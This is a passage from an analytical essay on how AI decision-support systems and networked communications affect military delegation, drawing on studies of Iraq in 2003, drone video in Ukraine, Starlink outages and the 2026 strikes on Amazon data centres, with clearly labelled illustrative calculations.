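| Faster communication, better information for the captain | 85 | 90 | 5 | 10 | Captain |
| Faster communication, better information for both | 85 | 97 | 12 | 10 | Brigade commander |

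The numbers are invented, but they show why "better technology" is too vague to predict who will decide. Easier communication moves the decision up to the brigade commander because the captain loses less by asking. When the captain has better information, the decision moves down because there is less to gain by asking. When both officers learn more, the result depends on which of them gains more information relevant to the decision. In the last row, the brigade commander comes out ahead by only two points, so a small error in any of the estimates would reverse the answer.

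Garicano tested these predictions with Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen in a 2014 study of about a thousand manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They measured a plant manager's autonomy by asking, for example, how much the manager could invest without approval from headquarters and who decided on hiring and new products. To measure production workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and divided up the tasks.

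Plant managers had more autonomy in firms that used enterprise resource planning, which keeps a company's orders, stock, production and accounts in one shared system. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks, which made communication easier.

A simple comparison of firms can't establish the cause, since a company that already trusts its plant managers may be more willing to buy them good software. The economists therefore used two outside influences on what firms bought. One was distance from the German town where SAP, the pioneer of enterprise software, is based, because firms nearby adopted such software more readily. The other was differences in telecommunications costs caused by regulation. The results became stronger, which makes a causal explanation more plausible,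 provided that neither influence affected autonomy in some other way.

This is the best quantitative evidence that the two kinds of tool have opposite effects. It also gives some support to the officers who want central analysis with local decisions, because enterprise software is a central, shared system, and plant managers who had this software made more decisions themselves. Hammes's complaint about business evidence still applies, though. A strike on the wrong building can't be undone, whereas a company's headquarters can judge a plant manager by months of results and reverse a bad hire.

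### Which kind of tool a central AI system is

A system like Maven is an information tool for the captain. It supplies much of what would otherwise have to come from headquarters, so the captain has less to gain by asking headquarters.

The system is also a communication tool, because officers at different echelons work on the same map. A brigade commander can now give an opinion about the river without first having the captain describe it. The system gives headquarters information too, including local detail that used to arrive late or not at all.

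Unlike earlier networks, AI may save the superior's attention. Moltke pointed out that one person can't do everyone's work. In Garicano's terms, the specialist's limited time restricts how many problems subordinates can refer upward. Software that picks out the three reports in a hundred that seem to need a decision relaxes that limit, so a division commander might intervene in many more fights than before. But the commander could equally use the time saved to think about next week's battle.

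So, judging by the economics, AI's effect on delegation depends on which knowledge the software supplies, and to whom. If it supplies planning skill and knowledge of neighboring units that the captain lacked, headquarters has less to add. If headquarters mainly lacked a view of the ford and now has one, the captain has lost an advantage. The captain may still know which platoon is exhausted, and I expect that kind of knowledge to matter more as the software makes everything else available to both of them.

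In Garicano's model, the worker decides when to ask for help, but in an army, a general can call a captain who has not asked. A call is easy for the general, but the captain loses time and may hesitate before the next decision. Because the captain bears most of the burden, commanders may intervene more often than is good for the force, even if they are all trying to help.

### What battalions could see in Iraq in 2003

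The invasion of Iraq was the US Army's first chance to try out these ideas in a large war. Commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their counterparts in the 1991 war, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004). Satellite-linked devices called Blue Force Tracker reported the positions of at least 2,500 vehicles.

On April 2, 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone led a battalion of the 3rd Infantry Division toward a bridge over the Euphrates, one of the most important objectives of the campaign. He had no information about who was defending it. After the battalion took the bridge, he received one intercepted message that an Iraqi brigade was coming south from the airport. At three the next morning, three brigades attacked from three directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armored personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers.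 Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," he recalled. The Americans still won because they had better training, equipment and air support.

Other front-line units had similar trouble. After studying the campaign, Walter Perry of the research organization RAND described a "digital divide" in which divisions and higher headquarters had an adequate view of the battle, while commanders at the front all complained that they did not. The main system for sending images relied on relay antennas that worked only when stationary, and the army was moving too fast for it. In three cases, the enemy attacked American vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence. One brigade's computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours at a time. Meanwhile, headquarters received so much data that it sometimes had to stop accepting it.

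Cammons and colleagues studied the same campaign more systematically. They conducted over fifty interviews, averaging two hours each, and surveyed 1,875 officers who had served in V Corps or the 3rd Infantry Division, of whom more than 530 responded. They concluded that the new sensors and networks had made the force more effective, with faster decisions and units able to fight farther apart. They also found a gap in connectivity below brigade level, and that officers had a poorer picture of the enemy than they had expected and relied mainly on voice communication to understand the situation.

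I would treat the favorable conclusion with some caution. The Pentagon office responsible for promoting network-centric warfare sponsored the study, and one of its three peer reviewers had commanded V Corps in the war. Fewer than 30 percent of the officers completed the survey, which opened more than a year after the fighting. The researchers also pointed out that the Iraqi forces were largely inept and never tried to disrupt the American networks. I would give more weight to the finding that information was failing to reach the lowest levels, because the sponsor had no obvious interest in it and Perry found the same thing independently.

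The commanders who had the good picture seem to have kept to their own jobs. According to the study, the division commander was involved in four separate brigade-sized fights at once, while the corps commander concentrated on supplying the current battle, preparing the next one and protecting the rear. This is weak evidence of restraint, however, because the links that failed to carry images down to a battalion would also have made it difficult to direct a platoon from above.

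The picture also showed friendly forces more clearly than the enemy. In an account published by AFCEA, Garstka claimed that networking had improved information sharing ten- to a hundredfold, but conceded that friendly and enemy positions were on different networks and that the enemy's were much less clear. A superior with such a display knows exactly where a company is but little about why it has stopped, and could easily order it to move.

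Advocates blamed the problems on fitting a network to an old hierarchy in which information went up and orders came down. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School gave MIT Technology Review a contrasting example from Afghanistan in late 2001. An Air Force pilot noticed lights in the mountains and radioed the person who ran a shared web page for special forces. That person passed the message to the teams in the area. One team identified a Taliban convoy and asked whether any bombers were nearby. Within minutes a Navy plane had blocked the road at both ends of the convoy, and a gunship then destroyed the convoy. No single person was in tactical command. The episode is close to what Cebrowski and Garstka had in mind. However, it involved small teams of highly trained soldiers with little risk of getting in one another's way, and the account comes from one enthusiastic witness.

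In *Army Network-Enabled Operations* (Bonds, Peters and colleagues, 2012), RAND later advised the Army to extend its network to lower echelons. The devices that small-unit leaders tried in the Mojave Desert in 2026 continue that effort. If they work, the Army can finally learn what happens when the front line and headquarters both have a good picture of the battlefield.

### A Stryker brigade and a laboratory game

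The experiment most often cited in favor of networking involved the Army's first Stryker brigade, which had wheeled armored vehicles and an extensive digital network. RAND compared the brigade's performance in a 2003 certification exercise in Louisiana with that of a light infantry brigade that had no comparable network. RAND rated the quality of information available to commanders at about 10 percent for the light brigade and about 80 percent for the Stryker brigade. The light brigade suffered about ten casualties for each one it inflicted, while the Stryker brigade suffered about one.

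A tenfold improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the network can't be credited with all of it because the Stryker brigade also had armored vehicles, more infantry and its own reconnaissance squadron. With only one exercise for the new brigade, the effects of these advantages can't be separated statistically. The headline results also measure information and casualties, not how often the brigade commander left a decision to a company or took one away.

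In a follow-up, RAND (2007) studied operations instead of exercises, comparing three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005: the 101st Airborne Division, which had limited digital communications, and two successive Stryker brigades. RAND examined whether networking gave a unit an information advantage and whether that advantage made it more effective in stability operations. Neither finding would show whether commanders delegated, because a brigade could do well on both measures while its colonel made all the decisions. The units also served at different times while Iraq was changing quickly, which makes them harder to compare.

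Laboratory experiments allow a fairer comparison of organizations. The Pentagon's command and control research program developed a computer game called ELICIT, in which 17 players try to work out the target, location and time of a fictional terrorist attack and who will carry it out. The game distributes 68 short facts among them, some useful and some not, and no player receives enough to solve the problem alone.

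In the hierarchical version, a coordinator oversees four teams, each with its own leader. Each team works on one part of the question and sees only the information posted on its own page, while the coordinator sees all four. In the "edge" version, named after Alberts and Hayes's idea, all 17 players are equals and see everything. Tara Leweling and Mark Nissen, who ran early trials at the Naval Postgraduate School, reported in 2007 that the edge groups generally performed better. Alberts later ran the game with simulated players under a wider range of conditions. The edge organization coped with the most conditions, but no organization was best in all of them.

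The game supports the claim that people solve a puzzle with scattered clues better when they can share information freely. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because the two versions differ in both who has the information and who is in charge. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to give everyone the same four pages and change only who has the right to decide. The experimenters also assign the form of organization at the start, so a coordinator in ELICIT can't become nervous halfway through and start directing individual players on an edge team, which is the kind of intervention Vego and Singer worried about. The game also leaves out the physical danger of acting slowly in combat.

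### Drone video and direction from above in Ukraine

Ukrainian commanders now have a live view of the front that the Americans in Iraq lacked. Rob Lee, an analyst who regularly speaks with Ukrainian brigade commanders, says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that every position streams drone video to command posts through Starlink satellite terminals. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an article based on periodic visits to Ukrainian forces over three years, reports that a battalion command post typically keeps six drones in the air, four of which track both sides along the line of contact.

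The article compares the result to an instrumented training range, where instructors can see everything a unit does. Even very good units make mistakes there because they don't know what the instructors know. The instructors discuss the mistakes afterwards and don't expect anyone to perform perfectly the next time. A senior commander with the same view of a real battle, however, sees the plan failing while there is still time to intervene.

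According to the article, such commanders have "a strong tendency to intervene". General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, often contacts battalion and company commanders directly in sectors he considers a priority, takes their reports and directs their actions. The article gives two understandable motives. Most generals have spent more of their careers on tactics than on running large operations, so under pressure they return to familiar work. They also want to save soldiers they can see heading into danger.

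A top commander who makes such calls may not notice the harm they do. Units that expect the calls begin to wait for them. The brigade and other headquarters in between lose track of what the commander wants and become passive, then struggle to take charge again when the commander's interest moves elsewhere. Meanwhile, the top headquarters has fewer people working on the larger campaign.

The same video also helps front-line units manage without their superiors. Nearly all Ukrainian drone feeds at the lower echelons go to a common system that anyone with the right credentials can watch. At a Ukrainian company command post in February 2024, six people followed the battle in real time with very little radio traffic. They could see what neighboring companies were doing and adjust their own decisions without asking headquarters. A Western company's command post, visited a month later, had comparable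 digital equipment but far more people, and it needed almost constant communication with its subordinate elements. This comparison rests on a few visits, and according to the article, Ukrainian units vary a lot in how well they coordinate this way.

Sometimes the senior commander should call. Suppose a company breaks through and keeps advancing just as enemy artillery disrupts the jammers that protect the company from drones. Its battalion may not be able to tell where the protection ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of radio signals can. The article uses this case to argue that training generals to keep quiet is not enough. The senior commander should warn the company where the danger begins and let the captain decide what to do about it.

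It is hard to know how much of the intervention in Ukraine comes from the video. The Ukrainian army inherited Soviet habits of command, and the article attributes the bad effects largely to culture. Eastern Brief's *One Army, Two Generals* repeats complaints from anonymous officers that Syrskyi's headquarters specified trench positions for platoons and even squads. The account openly favors one of Syrskyi's rivals, so it is weak evidence. If the complaints are true, though, they describe control that a headquarters could exercise without video, using only a map and a written order.

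Lee's description of the army's structure suggests another explanation, that a general who called a battalion may have been filling in for a missing level of command between the brigades and the top. Until Ukraine introduced permanent corps headquarters, a temporary command with rotating staff might be responsible for 20 brigades, whereas a corps has about five. Even after the reform, Ukraine's assault regiments typically report directly to Syrskyi instead of to the corps commander in whose area they fight.

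Monitoring by superiors can also change where commanders place soldiers. Lee suspects that some Ukrainian positions exist partly so that a commander can show a superior soldiers on the map. Russian commanders under pressure to take a village by a certain date sometimes send one soldier forward to film a flag. A general who trusts the display may then give orders that rely on a position nobody holds.

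*Dynamic Support Relationships* proposes that when a headquarters sees a company making an imperfect but useful advance, it should leave the company's plan alone and help with the weapons under its own command. It might suppress the artillery that threatens the advance, or send a drone to cover a flank the company has left open. This seems to me the most practical answer to the temptation to intervene, because it gives a worried commander something to do.

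### What nobody has measured about AI

These accounts show that senior officers in more than one army sometimes direct small units by video, but not how often. Interviewers are more likely to hear about a general who moved individual soldiers around from Baghdad than about one who watched a company for an hour and said nothing. The measured studies don't fill this gap, because they record speed, accuracy and casualties but not who made the decision.

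No published study has measured whether adding AI to a shared picture makes commanders delegate more or less. The Air Force's planning experiments compared people against software on the same task, and the Pentagon's figures for Maven are counts of users and targets. To answer the question, an army would need to know which echelon approved each kind of action before and after a unit received the system, how often superiors stepped in without being asked, and how long units waited for their superiors' decisions. Some of this should be recoverable from the software, since users can now order strikes in it. Commanders might also tighten approval rules when they adopt the system, as Boone's account of counterinsurgency suggests, so an army that simply compared approvals before and after could attribute to the software a change caused by a decision about risk.

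Interventions will be harder to count than they were with radios. A general who wants companies to take fewer risks can call each captain, and the captains will know they have been overruled. With a shared AI system, the general's staff can instead give safety more weight when the system ranks crossings. The top crossing on every company's list then changes, but no intervention is recorded.

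## What happens when communications fail?

A headquarters can't advise or overrule a company it can't reach. The enemy therefore has good reason to attack the links between them, and links also fail for other reasons. The military calls jammed, intermittent, slow or severed links "degraded communications". When this happens, a unit that depends on distant analysis may get no answer, a late answer, or a prompt answer based on old data. Old data is the hardest problem to notice, because the screen may look the same as when the link was working.

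### How links fail

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting on the same frequency. A radio signal's power falls roughly with the square of the distance it travels, so if a drone is five kilometers from its operator and one kilometer from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal arrives about 25 times stronger. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) reports that Russian jammers brought down many Ukrainian drones until Ukrainian engineers introduced better control links in spring 2024. The Russians then switched mainly to jamming the drones' video. They also jam satellite navigation so routinely that Ukrainian operators assume it will be unavailable.

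If the enemy jams a drone's video, the central software receives nothing from that drone. If only the navigation fails, the software may receive clear video with the wrong location and map a correctly identified tank to the wrong field.

Jamming often leaves gaps. *Decentralize or Defeat* (Martin, 2026) describes Ukrainian crews who expect their links to come and go and time their flights for short periods when Russian jammers are moving or overloaded. A company that asks for a plan during one of these gaps may lose the link before the answer arrives.

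Many units reach headquarters through a relay, such as an antenna on a hill, a drone or a satellite. Losing the relay cuts off every unit that has no other path. Large satellite networks are harder to break because many satellites can carry the same traffic, but Russia has reportedly been able to disrupt the Starlink network extensively for about a year, according to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*. Two NATO countries' intelligence services also suspect that Russia is developing an anti-satellite weapon (Fortune, 2026).

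A working link can still be too slow. Suppose a minute of drone video takes up 240 megabits, and a company's radio sends 64 kilobits a second. Sending the video would take more than an hour, while a 200-character message describing what the drone saw, where and when would take a fraction of a second. A central system that can work from short reports would still be useful, but a person or software at the front would have to do the first part of the analysis.

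A unit that keeps radio silence to hide its position can still receive broadcasts, so its map may stay current, but it can't ask questions or report what it sees. The advice its neighbors receive also gets worse, because headquarters no longer has the silent unit's reports.

Whatever the cause of the failure, a shared map needs to show how old its information is. On a digital map, an icon that has stopped updating can look like a vehicle that has stopped moving. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 2.5 kilometers in five minutes. Fighter Command's plotters took a counter off the table after fifteen minutes because its position was out of date by then.

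### Russian units lose Starlink

The best recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Russian units used smuggled terminals. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked all unregistered terminals in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, dates the block to February 5. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington dates it to February 1, perhaps because SpaceX had imposed a speed limit before the block. The limit disconnected terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometers an hour, to stop Russia from using them on attack drones (The War Zone, *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*).

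Both sides said the cut-off caused Russian forces serious trouble. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, called it a disaster for the Russians and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. Russian military bloggers complained that they had nothing comparable to use instead. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that attacks had fallen in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukrainian officials wanted to advertise a success, and the bloggers wanted better equipment for their army, so these accounts are better evidence that the cut-off hurt Russian forces than of how badly it hurt them.

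It is also unclear how long the damage lasted. OSW reports that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that by February 9 they were delivering large numbers of their own satellite terminals to the front. But on February 17 Ukrainian military intelligence still maintained that the substitutes did not work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian forces’ Starlink alternative fails* (2026). If both are right, the Russians began to replace the link within four days but had not restored good service after twelve.

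Losing one link could disable several services at once. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), many Russian units used groups on the messaging app Telegram to share coordinates and drone footage, coordinate air defenses and talk to headquarters. A position whose only internet connection was Starlink would have lost all of these if that connection failed.

Ukraine used the opportunity to counterattack and retook 201 square kilometers between February 11 and 15, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The outage probably helped, but the gains also depended on the Ukrainian troops and on where they attacked. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making long-range strikes on supply lines harder for Russia, but was unlikely to stop its attacks on supplies closer to the front.

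A captain with excellent judgment might call off an assault if he had no artillery support or didn't know where friendly troops were, so the fact that the Russian units stopped doesn't prove that their commanders lacked initiative. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that Russian units that had lost contact fired on their own side and killed an assault group of 12, though The War Zone could not verify this. If the claim is true, those units failed because they carried on without information that local judgment could not have supplied.

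### Ukraine's own interruptions

On October 14, Ukrainian terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometers an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometers an hour, and the day after that it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Full service returned on October 24, when the defense ministry measured stable connections at more than 400 kilometers an hour, according to its announcement in ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). American officials gave conflicting accounts of who had ordered the limits.

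Ukrainian forces reported Starlink dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The 7th Air Assault Corps canceled some drone missions in the southeast. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour travels about 400 to 800 meters during such a dropout, and its pilot can't steer it. The same interruption would hardly matter to a captain waiting for advice on where to cross a river. The harm from a short failure therefore depends on how quickly decisions must be made, and forces can plan remotely over a link that is too unreliable for flying drones.

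For some units, the disruption affected communications and air defense as well as fast drones. A soldier in an artillery unit in the Donbas told the Reuters reporter Sergiy Chalyi that internet speeds at the position had dropped, contact with headquarters had become much worse, and slower Starlink speeds had made it harder to detect and intercept incoming missiles and drones (Chalyi (2026), in *Starlink disruptions are being felt on the front lines of Ukraine*).

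The speed limit returned along the entire front in November. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reports that it had lasted five days by November 15 and that SpaceX told Ukraine the cause was technical. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones could not fly fast enough to reach their targets and that some Russian strikes had got through as a result.

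The units in these cases lost video, maps, messages and drone control at the same time as AI advice. The cases therefore show what a modern army loses when its communications fail, but not how much of the harm came from depending on central analysis.

### How reliable must the link be?

An example with made-up numbers can isolate the effect of depending on central advice. Suppose a company with a working link follows central advice and chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. A company with well-trained leaders who decide for themselves chooses correctly 75 percent of the time, with or without a link. A company that has learned to wait for advice chooses correctly only 40 percent of the time when it is cut off, mainly in cases where waiting is the best choice.

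Let *p* be the share of decisions for which the link works. The dependent company's chance of being right is

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

The dependent company does as well as the self-reliant company when 0.4 + 0.5*p* = 0.75, which gives *p* = 0.7. It does worse if the link works for less than 70 percent of decisions.

A third company might use central advice when it is available and fall back on trained judgment when it isn't. Its chance of being right is 0.9*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*), or 0.75 + 0.15*p*.

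| Link works for | Dependent company | Self-reliant company | Uses advice but can do without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of decisions | 87.5% | 75% | 89.3% |
| 80% of decisions | 80% | 75% | 87% |
| 70% of decisions | 75% | 75% | 85.5% |
| 50% of decisions | 65% | 75% | 82.5% |

The company in the last column does best in every row, which supports using central analysis as long as the company keeps the skill to decide without it. That skill adds less than two percentage points when the link works 95 percent of the time, but 17.5 points when it works half the time. An army that has fought for years with good links would see little benefit in training to fight without them, and might discover what it had neglected only when it faced an enemy who could jam them.

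In general, the break-even point is (local − waiting) ÷ (central − waiting), where each word stands for a chance of being right. Changing one assumption at a time by ten percentage points shows which matter most.

| Assumption | Break-even if 10 points lower | Break-even if 10 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained local judgment is right 75% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| Central advice is right 90% of the time | 87.5% | 58.3% |
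| The waiting company is right 40% of the time when cut off | 75% | 62.5% |

The quality of local judgment matters most in deciding whether to depend on central analysis. If captains are right 65 percent of the time, dependence is worthwhile when the link works half the time, but if they are right 85 percent of the time, the link must work nine-tenths of the time. An army that doesn't know how often its captains are right can't tell how reliable the link needs to be.

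The calculation depends on the share of decisions, not hours, for which the link works. A link might work for 95 percent of the hours in a month but for only half the decisions a company makes under attack, because the enemy jams hardest then. In those fights, the dependent company would be right 65 percent of the time and the self-reliant one 75 percent. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so average reliability is even more misleading if the decisions under attack matter more.

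### How late is too late?

A late answer may be worse than no answer if the company waits for it. Suppose central advice starts with a 90 percent chance of being right, and that chance halves every 20 minutes as the situation changes. After *t* minutes it is 0.9 × (1/2)^(*t*/20). It equals the 75 percent chance of an immediate local decision when

(1/2)^(*t*/20) = 0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 0.833

*t* = 20 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 5.3 minutes

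The 5.3 minutes have to cover sending the data, analyzing it, getting any approval and sending the answer back. Staff in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment needed 16 minutes, by which time the chance of being right in this example would have fallen to about 52 percent. The AI tools needed eight seconds, which would leave more than five minutes for transmission and approval. Faster software can therefore make distant advice useful where staff work would have come too late, but only if sending the data and getting approval don't use up the time saved.

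The time limit for headquarters to respond is proportional to how long the answer takes to lose half its value. Headquarters would have more than six hours for a supply plan that loses half its value in a day, and 79 seconds for a target whose value halves every five minutes.

Two other assumptions make the limit stricter than it might be in practice. A very old answer may still be right by luck, so its chance of being right may not fall to zero. If it falls toward 40 percent instead, with the gap halving every 20 minutes, the limit rises to about 10.3 minutes. The limit is also about 10.3 minutes if the local decision takes five minutes instead of being immediate and loses value at the same rate. A captain who can see when the data was collected can also decide at once and change course only if the late answer contains something new.

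### Exercises with broken links

Officers and analysts have long recommended practicing for communications failures. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security warned in 2023 that "our communications are going to break and fail" in places (Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). The US Army has tested networks under conditions meant to resemble real operations in a series of experiments called NetModX. According to Albon (2024), in *How an experiment in New Jersey could shape the Army’s future network*, they are meant to work out integrated network capabilities. Such tests can show whether a message gets through, but not how a captain would make decisions without it.

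No army appears to have published results from an exercise that compared AI-supported commanders with and without working links. The Air Force's DASH experiments did not test contested links either. There are therefore no measurements to compare with the numbers in the calculations above.

A military exercise could test how companies make decisions when they lose contact with a central AI system. Some companies would train with the system for several months and others without it. Umpires would then cut the links without warning when the companies had to make decisions, and record how long each company waited and whether it chose well. They should also slow some links and send old data over others, because a company that copes well with a blank screen may still trust a map that is 20 minutes out of date.

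### Models and data at the front

One remedy is to run a smaller AI model on a device the company carries or on a server in a nearby vehicle. Martin describes Ukrainian drones that already do something similar, navigating by machine vision and terrain matching when satellite signals fail. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is also meant to process some data at forward positions.

A local model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the central one. If it raised the dependent company's chance of being right during an outage from 40 to 65 percent, the break-even point would fall from 70 to 40 percent. But smaller models usually make more mistakes, especially in unusual cases. A local model also has only the company's own reports and whatever the device received before the link failed. It can help the captain compare the ford with the broken bridge, but its data won't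 include a better crossing that another company found after the link failed.

Devices also need power. One that draws 30 watts uses 720 watt-hours a day, or nearly five 150-watt-hour batteries, which someone has to carry or recharge. A device without a link also can't receive updates like the overnight retraining that enabled American software to find Russian tanks in the snow. Companies that have been out of contact for different lengths of time may therefore have different models and get different advice about the same target.

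Storing data in advance, or caching it, uses less power and works well for things that change slowly, such as terrain, the weight a bridge can bear and the superior's plan. Information about enemy positions goes out of date much faster. If the chance that a stored position is still right halves every 20 minutes, it falls to an eighth of its original value after an hour. Storage therefore helps most if the device shows each item's age and removes or fades items that are too old to use. Units also need a way to reconcile their records when contact returns, because each will have seen and done things the others don't know about.

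Better radio equipment can keep some links open, but it also has drawbacks. Flying relays protect Ukrainian operators' control stations from video jamming but reduce picture quality, which may make recognition harder for people and software. Ground beacons can replace satellite navigation but give less precise positions. Schwennesen and colleagues add that this equipment leaves front-line crews with more to configure and connect. Jamming can't cut the link to a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable, but the cable runs only to the operator, who may still be unable to reach headquarters.

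### Authority and habits for a loss of contact

Technology can't determine whether a captain who loses contact with the brigade may make decisions normally reserved for it, but commanders can settle this beforehand. Hostage and Broadwell's proposal for the Air Force, for example, would let a subordinate center take control after losing contact for a set time.

The set time is hard to choose. If authority passed down after every 20-second dropout, it could change hands many times an hour, and two commanders might each believe they had it. If it passed down only after an hour, the captain would lose the ford. Part of this problem is avoided if the captain may decide once further waiting would lose the opportunity and headquarters has not answered. Headquarters can still exclude some actions, such as a strike that risks escalation, but it must then accept that a company without a link will miss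 those chances.

Delegating authority in advance uses no electricity, but the accuracy of the decisions depends on the people who receive it. Delegation can also make units' actions less consistent with each other. In the earlier example of two drones and two search areas, crews that lost contact and chose alone would both fly north, for an expected 9.8 points. If they had agreed beforehand that drone 1 would search the south whenever they lost contact, they would still get 14.4 points. But if drone 1's radar failed and its crew sensibly went north instead, both drones would be in the same area again. Without a link, it is hard for units to stay coordinated through a fixed rule and also adapt on their own initiative.

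Rules like these also need updating. An authority that suited Monday's plan may be dangerous on Thursday if another brigade has moved into the area, so each authority should have an expiry time or a geographical limit.

Units also have to rehearse the switch. Rehearsal leaves less time for learning to use the central system, and headquarters can watch and correct less when the links are off, but it lets units test whether the simple alternatives work. After the February cut-off, The Insider expected Russian forces to lay cables and install old-fashioned telephone lines, which are much easier to set up before a link fails than during an attack.

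### When the link is good enough

Advocates of central analysis can reply that armies shouldn't design everything for the worst case. Ukraine's campaign against the Russian Black Sea Fleet supports this argument. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, attributes the success of Ukraine's explosive sea drones more to satellite links than to the boats. Operators on shore used the links to steer the boats and adapt to what the cameras showed. Ukraine got these boats into combat sooner than it could have developed fully autonomous ones. By 2026, its forces had destroyed or damaged roughly 30 percent of the naval forces centered on the fleet.

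Using an imperfect link was better than waiting until it was no longer needed. The same may be true for an air operations center with several cables and satellite connections, or for a logistics staff whose decisions can wait an hour. In the calculation above, even the dependent company does better than the self-reliant one whenever the link works for more than 70 percent of decisions. Spending heavily on local models for such units might help little.

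The reply is weaker for companies at the front, where jamming is heaviest and decisions are most urgent. It also doesn't justify using the best link for everything. An American engineer interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* warned that Ukrainian units default to Starlink even where simpler and cheaper connections would do. A company needs a fast link to send live video, but a field telephone is enough for it to learn that its neighbor has found a better crossing.

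## Single points of failure: data centres, suppliers and shared errors

Central analysis exposes a force to two kinds of failure because many units share one system. The first is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. If a missile hits the servers, a captain with a perfect connection can still get no answer. The second is a common-mode failure, in which the same fault strikes many units at once because they rely on the same thing. Twenty captains can, for example, receive the same wrong answer at the same moment.

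### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Maven runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, also runs on a public cloud. AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones" with separate power and cooling. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that a region's zones are within 100 kilometers of one another and linked by very fast connections. Customers can run the same service in several zones so that it keeps running if one zone fails.

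On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike set fire to a data center in one of the three zones of AWS's United Arab Emirates region. AWS (2026) reported in its incident log that firefighters had shut off the power, including the backup generators. For some hours, services that customers had spread across zones kept running, although heavy demand on the two remaining zones made new machines slower to start.

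The second zone lost power the next morning, about seventeen hours after the first. MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the same times. Within minutes of the first signs of trouble in the second zone, AWS was investigating a failure in Bahrain, where a drone had exploded near one of its facilities. AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly.

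AWS had built its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. With two down, customers often could not save or retrieve data. Machines already running in the third zone mostly kept working, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region, which limited the zone's value as a backup. The console that customers use to manage their services also partly failed when they needed it to move those services elsewhere.

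Engineers who plan for one loss usually have accidents in mind. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about 3 in 10,000. But an attacker who has just hit one zone may want to hit another. If a second loss follows the first half the time, the chance of losing two rises to about 1.5 percent, fifty times as high. Data can be copied quickly between zones that are close together, but a drone that can reach one can probably reach them all.

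Physical damage also lasts longer than most faults. AWS took less than six hours to fix an internal fault that disrupted a Tokyo zone in November. A strike reported at the start of April hit the Bahrain site again (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The whole AWS region became unavailable after a second zone failed that month. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone.

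Copies in neighboring zones did not always work, but customers with copies in another region fared much better. Most had left Bahrain before the second zone failed. Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed the site, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) found no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the company had already moved its customers.

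### What the strikes did to military computing

No military effect of the damage has been disclosed. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that an AWS spokesperson did not directly answer whether the damaged facilities held American government or military work, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, though contractors' data might have been in the Gulf.

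*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted any such work. American forces struck thousands more targets later that month, so their targeting software was probably running somewhere else. Iran's strikes show that an enemy can disable a cloud region, but not that an army lost its analysis as a result.

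Keeping the servers in the United States puts them out of range of Iranian drones, but a headquarters in the Gulf then needs a long connection to reach them. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Gorman warned that data centers have multiplied faster than the fiber routes between them, so traffic may have few other routes if a cable is cut.

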